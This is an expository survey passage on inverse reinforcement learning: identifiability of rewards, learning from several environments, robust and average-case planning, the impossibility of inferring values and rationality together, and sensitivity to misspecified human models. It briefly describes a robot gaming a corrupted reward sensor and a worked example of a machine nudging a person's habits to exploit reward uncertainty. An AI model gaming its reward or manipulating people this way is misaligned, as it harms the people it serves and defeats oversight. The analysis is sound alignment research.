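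The assumption that rewards depend only on the state and the action matters a great deal. If rewards can also depend on the outcome, potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged under every possible dynamics, so observing behaviour in any number of environments can't reveal it. That ambiguity is harmless if the engineer plans with the demonstrator's discount factor, but it can cause harm if he uses a different one, as the depot example shows.

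In practice, the conditions that are harder to meet concern the person. The commuter has to notice that jams have become more common, and her preferences and her tendency to make mistakes have to stay the same. If she keeps taking the motorway for a month out of habit, the observer will conclude that she doesn't mind jams. These conditions are easier to meet in a laboratory, where a trained operator can practise in each setting before anyone records demonstrations.

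### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations are expensive, so it helps to collect them where they are most informative. Villin and colleagues study a learner that can request a demonstration in any environment on a fixed list. Their examples are a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration, and a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions.

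Their method measures how strongly the expert's best policy in each environment would respond to small changes in each part of the reward. If changing one part would not alter the policy, demonstrations in that environment give no information about that part. The learner first goes through the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly asks for a demonstration in the environment expected to add the most new information.

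The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with weights of bounded size, and that the expert is optimal apart from an entropy bonus of known strength. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the largest loss in any environment on the list is at most

d⋆ × d_U / (number of demonstrations)

Here d_U is the number of independent directions in the reward that the environments can jointly reveal, and d⋆ is a related quantity that also accounts for noise. The bound holds once the initial phase has gathered enough information, as long as that phase takes up no more than half the rounds and the learner doesn't request too many demonstrations per round. A longer list of environments lengthens the initial phase but does not slow later progress. For a learner that cycles through the list throughout, the analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of d_U,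 which is worse when the list is long and repetitive.

For an environment that is not on the list, the bound has an additional term. This term is proportional to the square of the assumed limit on the weights and to how much behaviour in that environment depends on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations don't reduce this term. As with the gamble, the remaining harm depends on how large the hidden part of the reward could be.

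Villin and colleagues tested the method in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner had 100 demonstrations, either from a list of ten environments or from a single one, and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. When the listed environments differed from each other by similar amounts, IRL from a single environment had a worst-case loss of 0.182, compared with 0.151 for behaviour cloning from a single environment. Taking demonstrations from all ten environments in turn reduced the loss to 0.032, and choosing environments actively reduced it to 0.029. When some environments were much more distinctive than others, the worst-case losses were 0.244 for IRL from one environment, 0.200 for behaviour cloning, 0.196 for taking turns and 0.126 for active choice without the initial phase.

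In these tests, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than behaviour cloning, which simply copies the expert's actions, even though transfer is supposed to be the advantage of learning a reward. The transfer theorems lead one to expect this kind of failure. But the reward's features only labelled individual states and actions, so the learner had no informative features. A reward built from features such as speed limits and stop signs could be wrong in far fewer ways.

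Variety also seems to matter more than clever selection when every environment offers something new. Selection helped most in a second test, with 100 random mazes of 49 squares and three possible goals. Active choice without the initial phase matched in 20 demonstrations what taking the mazes in turn achieved in 100. The version with the initial phase, which the theorem requires, caught up with the version without it after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often selected unsolvable mazes. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders evenly over the open squares, which shows that she has no preference among them.

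Both tests used simulated experts who followed the assumed behavioural model exactly. Villin and colleagues show that an imperfect expert adds an error proportional to how suboptimal she is, so the method does not fail outright if the model is slightly wrong. However, they cannot calculate how long the initial phase should be, so they set it to a third of the budget. The environments were also small enough to solve exactly, unlike real settings such as a city or a kitchen.

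Other people can be part of the environment too. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider a ranger who wants to learn what poachers want. If she always patrols the same way, she sees only how they respond to that patrol. Bergerault and colleagues construct games in which no amount of such data can guarantee a good new patrol, whichever fixed patrol she uses. If she varies her patrols to gain information, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. They prove that no method can do fundamentally better. The result assumes that the poachers respond to each new patrol according to a known model of noisy choice, which would be hard to verify in the field.

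### Assuming that the reward is simple

When more demonstrations are unavailable, an observer may instead rely on assumptions about the reward's structure. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) make such assumptions about rewards that can change over time in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. These rewards are especially ambiguous because the observer can choose a different potential for every state at every time step.

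Shehab and colleagues look for the reward function that fits the behaviour with the fewest changes over time. Their algorithm starts at the end of the task and extends a period backwards for as long as an unchanging reward can explain the behaviour, then begins a new period. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in reasonable computing time. They also consider rewards built from as few features as possible, but use an approximation because the exact problem is hard.

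Requiring the reward to stay constant over time can remove much of the ambiguity when the task has a deadline. With 20 states, five actions and ten time steps, a policy that varies over time provides 1,000 equations. A reward that can change at each step has 1,000 unknowns, while a constant reward has only 100. In both cases, the value of each state at each step adds another 200 unknowns. As the deadline approaches, the agent faces a different decision in the same state, which gives the observer some of the same information as a second environment.

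Shehab and colleagues report that, in several small gridworlds, their rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those of existing methods. But the theorem guarantees only that the algorithm finds a simplest explanation, and the true reward may not be that simple. Assuming that it is would be reasonable for a courier who switches between collecting and delivering. For a commuter whose patience declines a little each minute, the same assumption would lead the observer to the wrong reward even with perfect data.

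### Acting without knowing which reward is true

If several candidate rewards remain, an engineer still has to choose a policy. Engineers usually pick any reward that fits and plan as if it were true. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead proposes choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the candidates.

Suppose the observer knows only that the commuter's penalties are either 20 and 60 or 35 and 0, and that the chance of a jam has risen to 50%. The motorway is 10.9 minutes worse for her than the back road if the first pair is correct, and 11.6 minutes better if the second is. A car that takes the motorway on 52% of mornings leaves her about 5.6 minutes worse off on average in either case, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss. That is about half of what she could lose if the car always took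 the same road, but it is still a large loss on a 30-minute trip.

The algorithm that Lazzati and Metelli develop in detail has a narrower task, which is to estimate how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest differences that any candidate reward allows and reports the midpoint. They prove that, with enough data, the error is at most a chosen margin above the smallest achievable worst-case error. The data required grows with the size of the environment and the length of the task. The proof requires rewards between 0 and 1, and at least one candidate that satisfies all the evidence with room to spare.

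They illustrate it with a simulated person, Alice, who has preferences over a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The learner had one demonstration and five comparisons between policies or trajectories, and had to estimate how much Alice preferred always steering right to always steering left. The candidate reward functions gave values from −0.62 to 1.02. The true value was 0.39, so estimating with the midpoint, 0.2, gave an error of 0.19. The worst-case error was 0.82 for the midpoint and 1.64 for an arbitrary candidate. Since the range includes zero, the evidence did not show which policy Alice preferred. An engineer who had picked one candidate would not have known that, but one who saw the range would have a reason to ask Alice more questions before deploying anything.

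Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, object that planning for the worst case can be too cautious and that the calculation is generally hard in a new environment. It also requires a limit on the size of rewards, since without one the worst case is infinitely bad. It is unclear how the choice of limit affects the result.

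They propose to minimise the average loss over the candidates instead. This turns out to be simple, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. For any policy π,

average over R of [max J_R(π′) − J_R(π)] = constant − J_R̄(π)

where R̄ is the average of the candidate rewards. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the best policy for the average reward, and the engineer only has to plan once. With equal weight on the commuter's two candidates, the average penalties are 27.5 for a clear road and 30 for a jam. The motorway then costs 29.65 with the walk, slightly less than the back road, so the car takes it every morning. If the true penalties are 20 and 60, she loses the full 10.9 minutes.

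The average depends on how much weight each candidate gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others, because some policies are optimal under more of those rewards. They choose the set of candidates so that every policy the expert might have demonstrated is equally likely in advance, and derive a formula for the average reward under each of the three standard behavioural models. An engineer can estimate this average from recorded demonstrations alone, so the condition on data is easy to meet. But nothing suggests that real people are equally likely to demonstrate every possible policy. Most commuters dislike traffic jams, and an engineer who assumes this will probably do better than one who treats liking them as equally plausible.

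## Can values and rationality be inferred together?

In the results so far, the observer knows the commuter's behavioural model. In practice, he has to infer it from the same choices he uses to infer her reward.

Suppose a commuter's motorway route always takes 30 minutes and her back-road route always takes 25, but she takes the motorway every morning. She may like motorways enough to give up five minutes for one. She may want to save time but misjudge how long the two routes take. Or she may hate her job and want to be late. All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly.

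By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations change with the evidence as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | explanation A) / P(evidence | explanation B)

Both explanations give the motorway a probability of 1 every morning, so the ratio stays at 1 however many mornings the observer watches. If he starts out thinking that a liking for motorways is twice as likely as a misjudgement, he should still think so after ten years. Her record does count against some other explanations. For example, if she tossed a coin each morning, the chance of her taking the motorway ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024.

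The odds matter to anyone designing a car that chooses her route. Suppose that, if she likes motorways, the pleasure is worth eight minutes to her. The motorway takes five minutes longer, so choosing it leaves her three minutes better off if she likes motorways and five minutes worse off if she has misjudged the times. Ignoring the possibility that she wants to be late, the car should take the motorway only if the probability that she likes motorways is above 5/8. An engineer who starts with odds of two to one that she likes them will choose the motorway, while one who starts with even odds will choose the back road, and they could watch her drive for years and still disagree.

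They could also put up a sign showing both travel times. If she then switches to the back road, it seems she had misjudged the times. But she might have switched because she enjoys obeying signs, and if she stays on the motorway, she may simply not believe the sign. Most people would find some of these explanations far-fetched, but they would be relying on what they already believe about people, because nothing in her record shows which explanation is right.

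### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this difficulty is general. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, with values between −1 and 1, and p is her behavioural model, which they call a planner. The planner is a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer already knows her whole policy π, meaning what she would do in every possible state, so he would learn nothing more by watching her. A pair is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

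According to their first theorem, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The theorem's second part, that any planner capable of producing π does so for at least one reward function, is true by definition. So behaviour never rules out a reward function, and it rules out only those planners that could not have produced it under any reward.

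The result doesn't depend only on a planner that ignores its input. Suppose the commuter wants either to save time or to lose it, and there are four possible planners: always serve her wish, always defeat it, always take the motorway, or always take the back road. That makes eight pairs of wish and planner, four of which put her on the slower motorway. She wants to save time in two of those four and to lose it in the other two. If all eight pairs were equally likely beforehand, seeing her take the motorway leaves each wish with a probability of 50%.

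The same thing happens with any number of states. The probability of seeing policy π from someone with reward R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. If every planner is equally likely, this comes to one divided by the number of policies, whatever R is, so the behaviour is no evidence about the reward at all. It becomes evidence only once the observer favours some planners over others. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

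Watching her in more environments helped when the observer knew how reliably she chose the better road. It doesn't help when the observer must infer both her values and her rationality, because her policy already covers what she would do in every environment, and many pairs of values and rationality still fit all of it.

### The cost of guessing

A machine that cannot identify the reward might still look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann show how little it can guarantee by using a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which concerns machines that receive false reward signals. For example, a household robot might get the maximum reading by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If any kind of falsification is possible, the robot cannot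 tell whether the false reading is the one in the shower or the one it gets for baking a cake. In much the same way, a machine cannot identify a person's reward when the person's planner is unknown.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its reverse, −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest values that any policy can achieve under R. Reversing the reward reverses the sign of every value, so the highest value under −R is −m. The regret of a policy π is then

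M − J(π) under R, and J(π) − m under −R

The two regrets add up to M − m, so the larger is at least (M − m)/2. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy under R. If we choose the R that makes M − m largest, every policy therefore risks at least half of the largest possible regret.

Suppose the commuter may want either to save five minutes or to lose them. A car that chooses its road by coin toss each morning has an average regret of 2.5 in both cases, while one that always takes the back road has a regret of either 0 or 5. No policy can guarantee less than half the maximum regret, and a machine that optimizes a single reward function can reach the maximum if the opposite function is the true one.

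The argument works only if neither R nor −R has been ruled out. If we can justifiably assume that the commuter doesn't want to be late, this proof doesn't apply, though other pairs may still cause problems.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

Mathematicians call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems. They show that any method that does well on some problems must do badly on others. They are rarely alarming, because a preference for simple explanations usually gets around them. Infinitely many curves fit the same points, for example, but a scientist sensibly chooses a smooth one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this remedy fails when the task is to infer values.

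They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. An observer who prefers simple explanations halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit it needs. They construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit a person's behaviour perfectly but from which the observer learns nothing sensible about her values. The table below lists them, along with her real pair in reverse.

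| Reward function | Planner | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Returns her actual policy, whatever the reward | Anything, since nothing matters |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy her |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Avoid doing what she does |
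| Her real reward function with every value reversed | Her real planner, applied to the reverse of the reward it receives | Make her as badly off as possible |

The degenerate pairs are simple because a little extra code can build them from any compatible pair (p, R). Applying p to R gives her policy π, and a few more lines turn π into a planner that ignores its input and attach a reward of zero. If this code takes at most c bits, adding it to the shortest program that produces a compatible pair gives a degenerate pair at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. The same reasoning covers the pairs that reward or punish her for whatever she does, since the extra code only has to check whether an action matches π and then search for the highest or lowest reward.

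The reversed pair has the opposite reward but is almost the same length as the original, because it adds only two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner. The commuter's planner receives −R, reverses it to R, and proceeds exactly as before. So if her behaviour can be explained by wanting to save time and misjudging the roads, it can also be explained by wanting to waste time, planning to defeat that wish, and misjudging the roads.

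Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting the program's running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its reward, because it takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. With a slightly different definition of a planner, it doesn't exclude the other two degenerate pairs either. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't exclude a reward of zero, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone doesn't exclude a planner that just picks the action with the highest reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out all three pairs, but it could still allow a mixture, such as a commuter who ignores her reward on weekdays and values whatever she does at weekends.

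### Is the true explanation more complicated?

These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close in length to the shortest compatible pair, but they don't establish how long the true pair is. If the true pair were the shortest, an observer who always chose the shortest compatible pair would find it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the "true" pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational, takes considerably longer to describe. One of their arguments is that such a pair has to specify the exact size of every bias. In experiments on anchoring, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people overlook this complexity because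 judging one another feels easy, just as walking feels easy but is hard to program.

This argument is weak on its own. A full description of someone's behaviour must also record what she would pay for chocolate after seeing a high number, and the degenerate pairs contain that description, so they are complicated for the same reason.

Their other main argument is that an observer needs information beyond behaviour to say which of a person's choices are mistakes. Americans and Indians explain the same actions in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds when they hear the arguments. The observer has to settle such disputes, and the person's behaviour doesn't settle them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without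 finding one.

But the shortest description of some data can contain information that the data do not. A program that computes a million digits of √2 is far shorter than the list of digits, even though it also specifies a method of calculation. Similarly, the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour might compute what she wants and how she pursues it. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true pair, because they would have to contain it.

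A "law" that prints out the history of the universe whatever the initial conditions would explain that history, but few physicists would take this as a reason to distrust simplicity. The comparison with inferring values is imperfect, because a person may have no separate part that works as a reward function, in which case the shortest program for her behaviour need not divide it into values and mistakes. Even if the true pair of planner and reward function is the shortest, the reversed pair is longer by only two minus signs. Each extra bit these require would halve the reversed pair's probability, so it would take ten bits to make it about a thousand times less likely.

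The size of c therefore matters, and it depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, a single symbol could stand for any chosen pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which c is intuitively low enough, but they give no number. NeurIPS accepted the paper and published the reviewers' comments in 2018. One reviewer had asked for an upper limit on the corresponding constant in the draft. The same reviewer thought that the regret theorem was essentially the same as Everitt and colleagues' and that the argument about simplicity was the real advance. Another complained that the draft made strong claims without any experiment on people.

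### When a machine has to do better than the person

None of this prevents a machine from predicting or copying someone, since neither requires an opinion about why she acts as she does.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He argues that finding a reasonable approximation to what she wants would still be an open problem. A perfectly accurate model of her would only allow a machine to imitate her. To improve on her choices, the machine must know which of them are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of her errors "the main affair". He expects simple error models to be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

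Armstrong gives a more everyday example in *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*. A company wants to remove clickbait, which he defines roughly as something people click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. Programmers choose examples, train a network on them, and correct its errors. This may well work, but each correction depends on the programmers' sense of what users really want. The network is likely to make mistakes where users differ from the programmers, or where new kinds of post appear that the programmers never considered.

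The problem is worse if the machine can also change what people do. Suppose that leaving someone alone is worth 10 under the reward function she almost certainly has. The machine could push her into new habits worth 9.95 under that function, but 20 under an odd one that it considers 1% likely. The expected value of pushing her is 0.99 × 9.95 + 0.01 × 20 = 10.05, so a machine that maximises expected reward will do it. Afterwards, her behaviour is equally consistent with two theories, that she always valued the new habits and that the machine overrode her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this kind of case in an appendix.

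### How people read one another

People constantly infer what others want and are often right, so the theorem would have to be flawed if it made this impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as valuable or as approximately rational.

Rohin Shah, who included Christiano's essay in a series of posts on value learning, finds it surprising that people understand one another so well. In the discussion of *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), he suggests that they may be born with the right expectations. Another participant proposes that people use their own brains to simulate the similar brains of others, and notes that they have more trouble understanding people whose brains work very differently. In *Preferences as an instinctive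 stance*, Armstrong adds that people apply the same machinery to the weather, and so came to explain thunder as the anger of a god. "Thor is angry" seems simpler to them than electromagnetism only because they already understand anger.

This reply reconciles the theorem with everyday experience and makes it less threatening, because every programmer already has the assumptions that a machine would need. It remains uncertain whether anyone can get those assumptions into the machine, and how often they are wrong. People usually check their reading of someone against her own account or a friend's opinion, but she and the friend share the same assumptions, so these checks can miss errors in them.

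A deeper objection is that there may be no real difference between a person and her reversed counterpart. One of Armstrong's commenters imagines a chess program that looks for the highest score, and another that reverses every score and looks for the lowest. If the second program runs on a computer that also stores positive and negative numbers the opposite way round, the same wires carry the same signals in both machines. The commenter concludes that the two differ only in how we describe them, and suggests looking at something else, such as what misery feels like.

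Armstrong agrees about the description. He sees having preferences as an interpretation that people adopt for a purpose, rather than a fact about the world, much as the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we treat things as rational agents to predict them. If Armstrong is right, no amount of evidence could reveal the correct interpretation, and engineers have to choose one. Even if the commenter is right that there is a fact to find, engineers still have to tell the machine that misery is bad.

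### Evidence from outside behaviour

The theorem applies to an observer who sees only a person's behavior. Examining her internal reasoning might reveal more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is very strong and loses only if Bob has two particular cards, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win because her hand is so strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he will because he seems confident.

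If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which explanation of her behaviour is right. The code might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below 50%. But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of winning, and brains have no such labels. In practice, an observer would watch Alice in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that interpreting those situations also requires normative assumptions.

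The theorem still applies if we take the easier route of asking people what they want, because speech is also behaviour. If the commuter says she takes the motorway because it is faster, she may be sincerely mistaken or making an excuse. Shah suggests assuming that what people say and do should mostly agree, with rules for handling conflicts. In a comment on one of Armstrong's posts, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of, since different biases affect each. For example, people tend to be more impatient in their actions than in their stated preferences.

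An engineer could show the commuter both travel times and ask which road she wants the car to take. Accepting her answer requires the normative assumption that her informed judgement should count for more than her habits. Few people would object to that assumption here, but it is harder to apply to someone whose answer depends on how the engineer phrases the question. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change what people say they value.

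### How weak could the assumption be?

A no-free-lunch theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possibility, but leaves open what can be guaranteed once some possibilities are excluded. Everitt and colleagues draw this lesson from their own result, then assume that certain states are free of false rewards and that only a limited number of the others are affected. They prove that even under these assumptions, a machine that reasons carefully about possible falsification can do almost as badly as possible. Assumptions that avoid the theorem may therefore still be too weak to guarantee good performance.

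For a person, a natural starting point is to assume that, over all her decisions, she does better by her own standards than someone who chose at random:

J(π) > J(random)

This weak assumption excludes three of the four pairs in the table. A reward of zero makes both sides of the inequality equal. If the inequality holds for her real reward, reversing that reward reverses the inequality. A reward that punishes whatever she does fails for a similar reason. The remaining pair rewards her for whatever she does, and a machine that maximises that reward merely copies her.

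However, we can infer little about any single decision from the assumption, because a commuter who is sensible in general may still misjudge one road. Applying the assumption to the commute alone would make the inference worse. Her commute takes 30 minutes if she always uses the motorway, but would average 27.5 if she tossed a coin to choose her route. The observer would have to conclude that she doesn't want to save time, even if she has simply made a mistake.

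Observers can learn much more if they also assume that mistakes in different decisions are independent. Suppose the commuter serves her own wishes 60% of the time. The observer looks at 100 different decisions, each with a punctual and an unpunctual option, and she takes the punctual one in 60 of them. If both wishes were equally likely beforehand, the odds that she wants to be punctual rather than late are

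(0.6 / 0.4)^(60 − 40) ≈ 3,300 to 1

But if a single disposition makes her serve her wishes in all 100 decisions or in none, the observer learns no more from them than from one decision, and the odds never exceed 3 to 2. Human biases are often systematic, so real cases probably fall between full independence and this extreme. Most of the evidence in this example comes from assuming that her decisions are independent, and very little from assuming that she does slightly better than chance.

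One commenter on the clickbait post suggests assuming that human values are simple and that people are quite good at pursuing them. Armstrong objects that assuming simplicity favours the conclusion that people have no values at all, and that assuming competence, if it means rationality with random errors, would lead us to misread systematic biases. The commenter replies that an engineer could refine the inferred values, since they would at least be related to the real ones. With this approach, we would probably infer that the commuter likes motorways. If she has misjudged the journey times, that is wrong, but it is much closer to the truth than inferring that she wants to be late.

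Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which engineers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". The labels give the machine a rough idea of what a preference is, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers, fiction and Wikipedia. In the other scenario, the machine has no labels, so the text is only more behaviour to predict, and the machine could treat every sentence as a calculated move, like a dishonest politician's speech.

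In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labelled examples to separate. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a matter of taste, because in both cases something about the situation changes what a person will pay. Racial bias and hindsight bias look quite different from anchoring and from each other. A machine might then classify the labelled examples correctly but fail on new ones, and greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories would be unclear. Trying to learn people's biases from data is one way to find out which scenario is closer to the truth.

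## How much error in the model of the human is tolerable?

Any behavioural model that an engineer writes down will be wrong somewhere, because nobody has a complete theory of how people turn wishes into actions. The practical question is whether a model that is nearly right leads to a reward that is nearly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a precise test. Suppose a person with true reward R* behaves according to one behavioural model, g, while the observer assumes another, f. With unlimited data, the observer settles on some reward R_H for which

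f(R_H) = g(R*)

Suppose a learner infers a reward function R_H that, under its assumed model of the human, reproduces the human's behaviour exactly. The assumed model passes the test if every such R_H is close enough to the human's true reward function R*, whatever R* is. A lenient version of the test requires only that the two reward functions have the same best policies, while a stricter version requires that they rank all policies identically.

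### Which mistakes are harmless

In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate work out which errors each standard model can tolerate. Under the lenient version, the Boltzmann model is fairly robust. An observer who assumes it will correctly identify the best policies for anyone who tries every action occasionally and takes the best action most often. How often she errs and which mistakes she favours don't matter as long as the best action is still her most frequent one in each state, because the observer treats the most frequent action as the most valuable.

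The commuter can take the motorway, which takes 28 minutes, the back road, which takes 30, or the ring road, which takes 32. If she often forgets that the back road exists, she might take the motorway on 50% of mornings, the ring road on 30% and the back road on 20%. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 would infer that the ring road is worse than the motorway by ln(50/30), or about 0.5 minutes, and the back road by ln(50/20), or about 0.9 minutes. The true differences are 4 and 2 minutes, so the observer gets both sizes wrong and ranks the two slower roads in the wrong order, but a car that maximises the inferred reward still takes the motorway.

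The condition is demanding because it has to hold in every state. A commuter who takes the slower road every morning out of habit violates it. So does a traveller who sensibly prefers a direct train because she sometimes misses connections. An observer using the Boltzmann model would conclude from her choice that the direct train is also best for a machine that never misses connections.

To recover the full ranking of policies, the observer must have the model of the human exactly right, except for the noise level β. Doubling the rewards while halving β leaves the human's choices unchanged, so an error in β only rescales the inferred reward. But this holds only if β is the same in every state. Suppose the commuter is alert in the morning (β = 1), when the motorway saves 2 minutes, and tired in the evening (β = 0.25), when it saves 4. She takes the motorway on 88% of mornings and 73% of evenings.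 An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout infers savings of 2 minutes in the morning and 1 minute in the evening. If a new toll makes her willing to pay for only one motorway trip a day, a car relying on these estimates will choose the morning trip and save her 2 minutes instead of 4.

The same result holds for maximum causal entropy, with the weight α in place of β. The optimality model is the most fragile. It assumes that whatever the person does is best for her, so whenever her behaviour is not optimal, the observer infers a reward whose optimal policies are wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that it fails even the lenient test against every alternative model.

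### Wrong beliefs about the environment

The observer may also be wrong about the dynamics or the discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that, however slight the mistake, no standard model guarantees any bound smaller than 0.5 on the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards, where the maximum distance is 1. The proof builds on their transfer theorems and uses the fact that no inferred reward can be close to both of two opposite rewards that produce the same behaviour.

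Suppose the motorway jams on 20% of mornings but the observer believes it jams on 30%. With β = 0.5, the original commuter takes it on 63% of mornings. The observer correctly infers from this that its average penalty is 28.9, against 30 for the back road. If he knows that her penalty for a clear morning is 20.9, including the walk, he infers a penalty of 47.6 for a jam instead of the true 60.9. This error is moderate, and he still ranks the motorway above the back road.

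Without that knowledge, he might settle on 34.9 for a clear road and 14.9 for a jam, which also average 28.9 at his odds. At the real odds they average 30.9, so a car that uses the real odds takes the back road. A car that uses the observer's mistaken odds takes the motorway, as she does, because the errors in the odds and the learned reward cancel out. An engineer who improves the traffic forecast without relearning the reward could therefore make the car worse.

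As with transfer, the damage depends on how strange a reward the algorithm may return. In this example, any candidate reward that penalises jams keeps the car on the motorway. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano and colleagues (2021) instead designed an algorithm to withstand wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate cite it as an example of the more robust methods they think the field needs.

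### Choices near fifty-fifty

Small errors in the observed policy can also cause trouble when everything else is right. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses between A and B, and chooses A with probability p. As with the three roads, the observer infers her preference from the ratio of her choice frequencies. The inferred strength of her preference for A over B is ln(p / (1 − p)).

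The inferred preference is +0.04 if p is 0.51 and −0.04 if p is 0.49. This change of two percentage points reverses its sign, and because STARC distances ignore a reward's scale, the two rewards are as far apart as possible. Telling 51% from an even split with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 observations, or 27 years of daily commuting, so a real observer could easily get the sign wrong.

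Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a behavioural model tolerates small changes in the policy if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model has this property under STARC distance, because a very weak preference and its opposite are far apart by that measure but lead to almost the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof only establishes a problem for rewards very close to zero.

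They show that requiring every reward function to have a certain size doesn't exclude these cases. Potential shaping could add the earlier bonus of 9 for entering a road and penalty of 10 for leaving it to both the preference of 0.04 and its reverse, which would make both reward functions large enough to qualify. But if the observer got the sign wrong, the person would still lose only 0.04.

The error therefore looks trivial in absolute terms, but that conclusion depends on knowing β. A visitor without a map might take each of two unmarked roads about half the time, even though one takes an hour longer. An observer who assumes β = 1 would conclude that she hardly cares which road she takes. If he also gets the sign of the reward difference wrong, her car will take the slower road on every trip. Near-even choices can come from indifference or from confusion, and the reassuring remark about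 rewards close to zero applies only to indifference.

### Choices near certainty

When p is close to 1, the inferred preference keeps its sign, but its size becomes unreliable. Raising p from 0.999 to 0.9999, a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point, increases the inferred preference by a third, from 6.9 to 9.2.

Small recording errors can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a driver chooses A 99.99% of the time, but the log shows the wrong choice once in a thousand entries. The machine sees A about 99.89% of the time and infers a preference of 6.8 in log-odds instead of 9.2. This is harmless if the machine only has to make the same choice, since it picks A either way. It matters when A competes with something she values at 8, because the machine will then give up A even though she values it more.

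Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, analyse the same difficulty with slot machines. An observer watches a player who is still working out which machine pays best, and tries to infer how much better the player believes one machine is than another. As the player settles on a favourite, very different beliefs lead to nearly the same behaviour, so small errors in the estimated probabilities of the player's choices become large errors in the inferred beliefs. Petriconi and colleagues therefore measure accuracy only on rounds in which the player picks another machine and both that machine and the favourite had at least a minimum probability of being picked. They can bound the error on those rounds even if the player only approximately follows the assumed rule, but a player who learns quickly leaves few of them.

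### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a more optimistic analysis in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They assume that the reward depends on unknown parameters θ, and that the observer picks the parameters that make the recorded actions most likely. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

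When actions are continuous, like a steering angle, then for any assumed model of the human and any set of recorded actions, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameter θ is more than half its largest possible value. For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward favours numbers near 0 when θ is near 0 and numbers near 1 when θ is near 1. The observer records a single choice of 1 and concludes that θ is about 1. In fact θ is about 0, but the person hugely overvalues a tiny interval around the number she chose.

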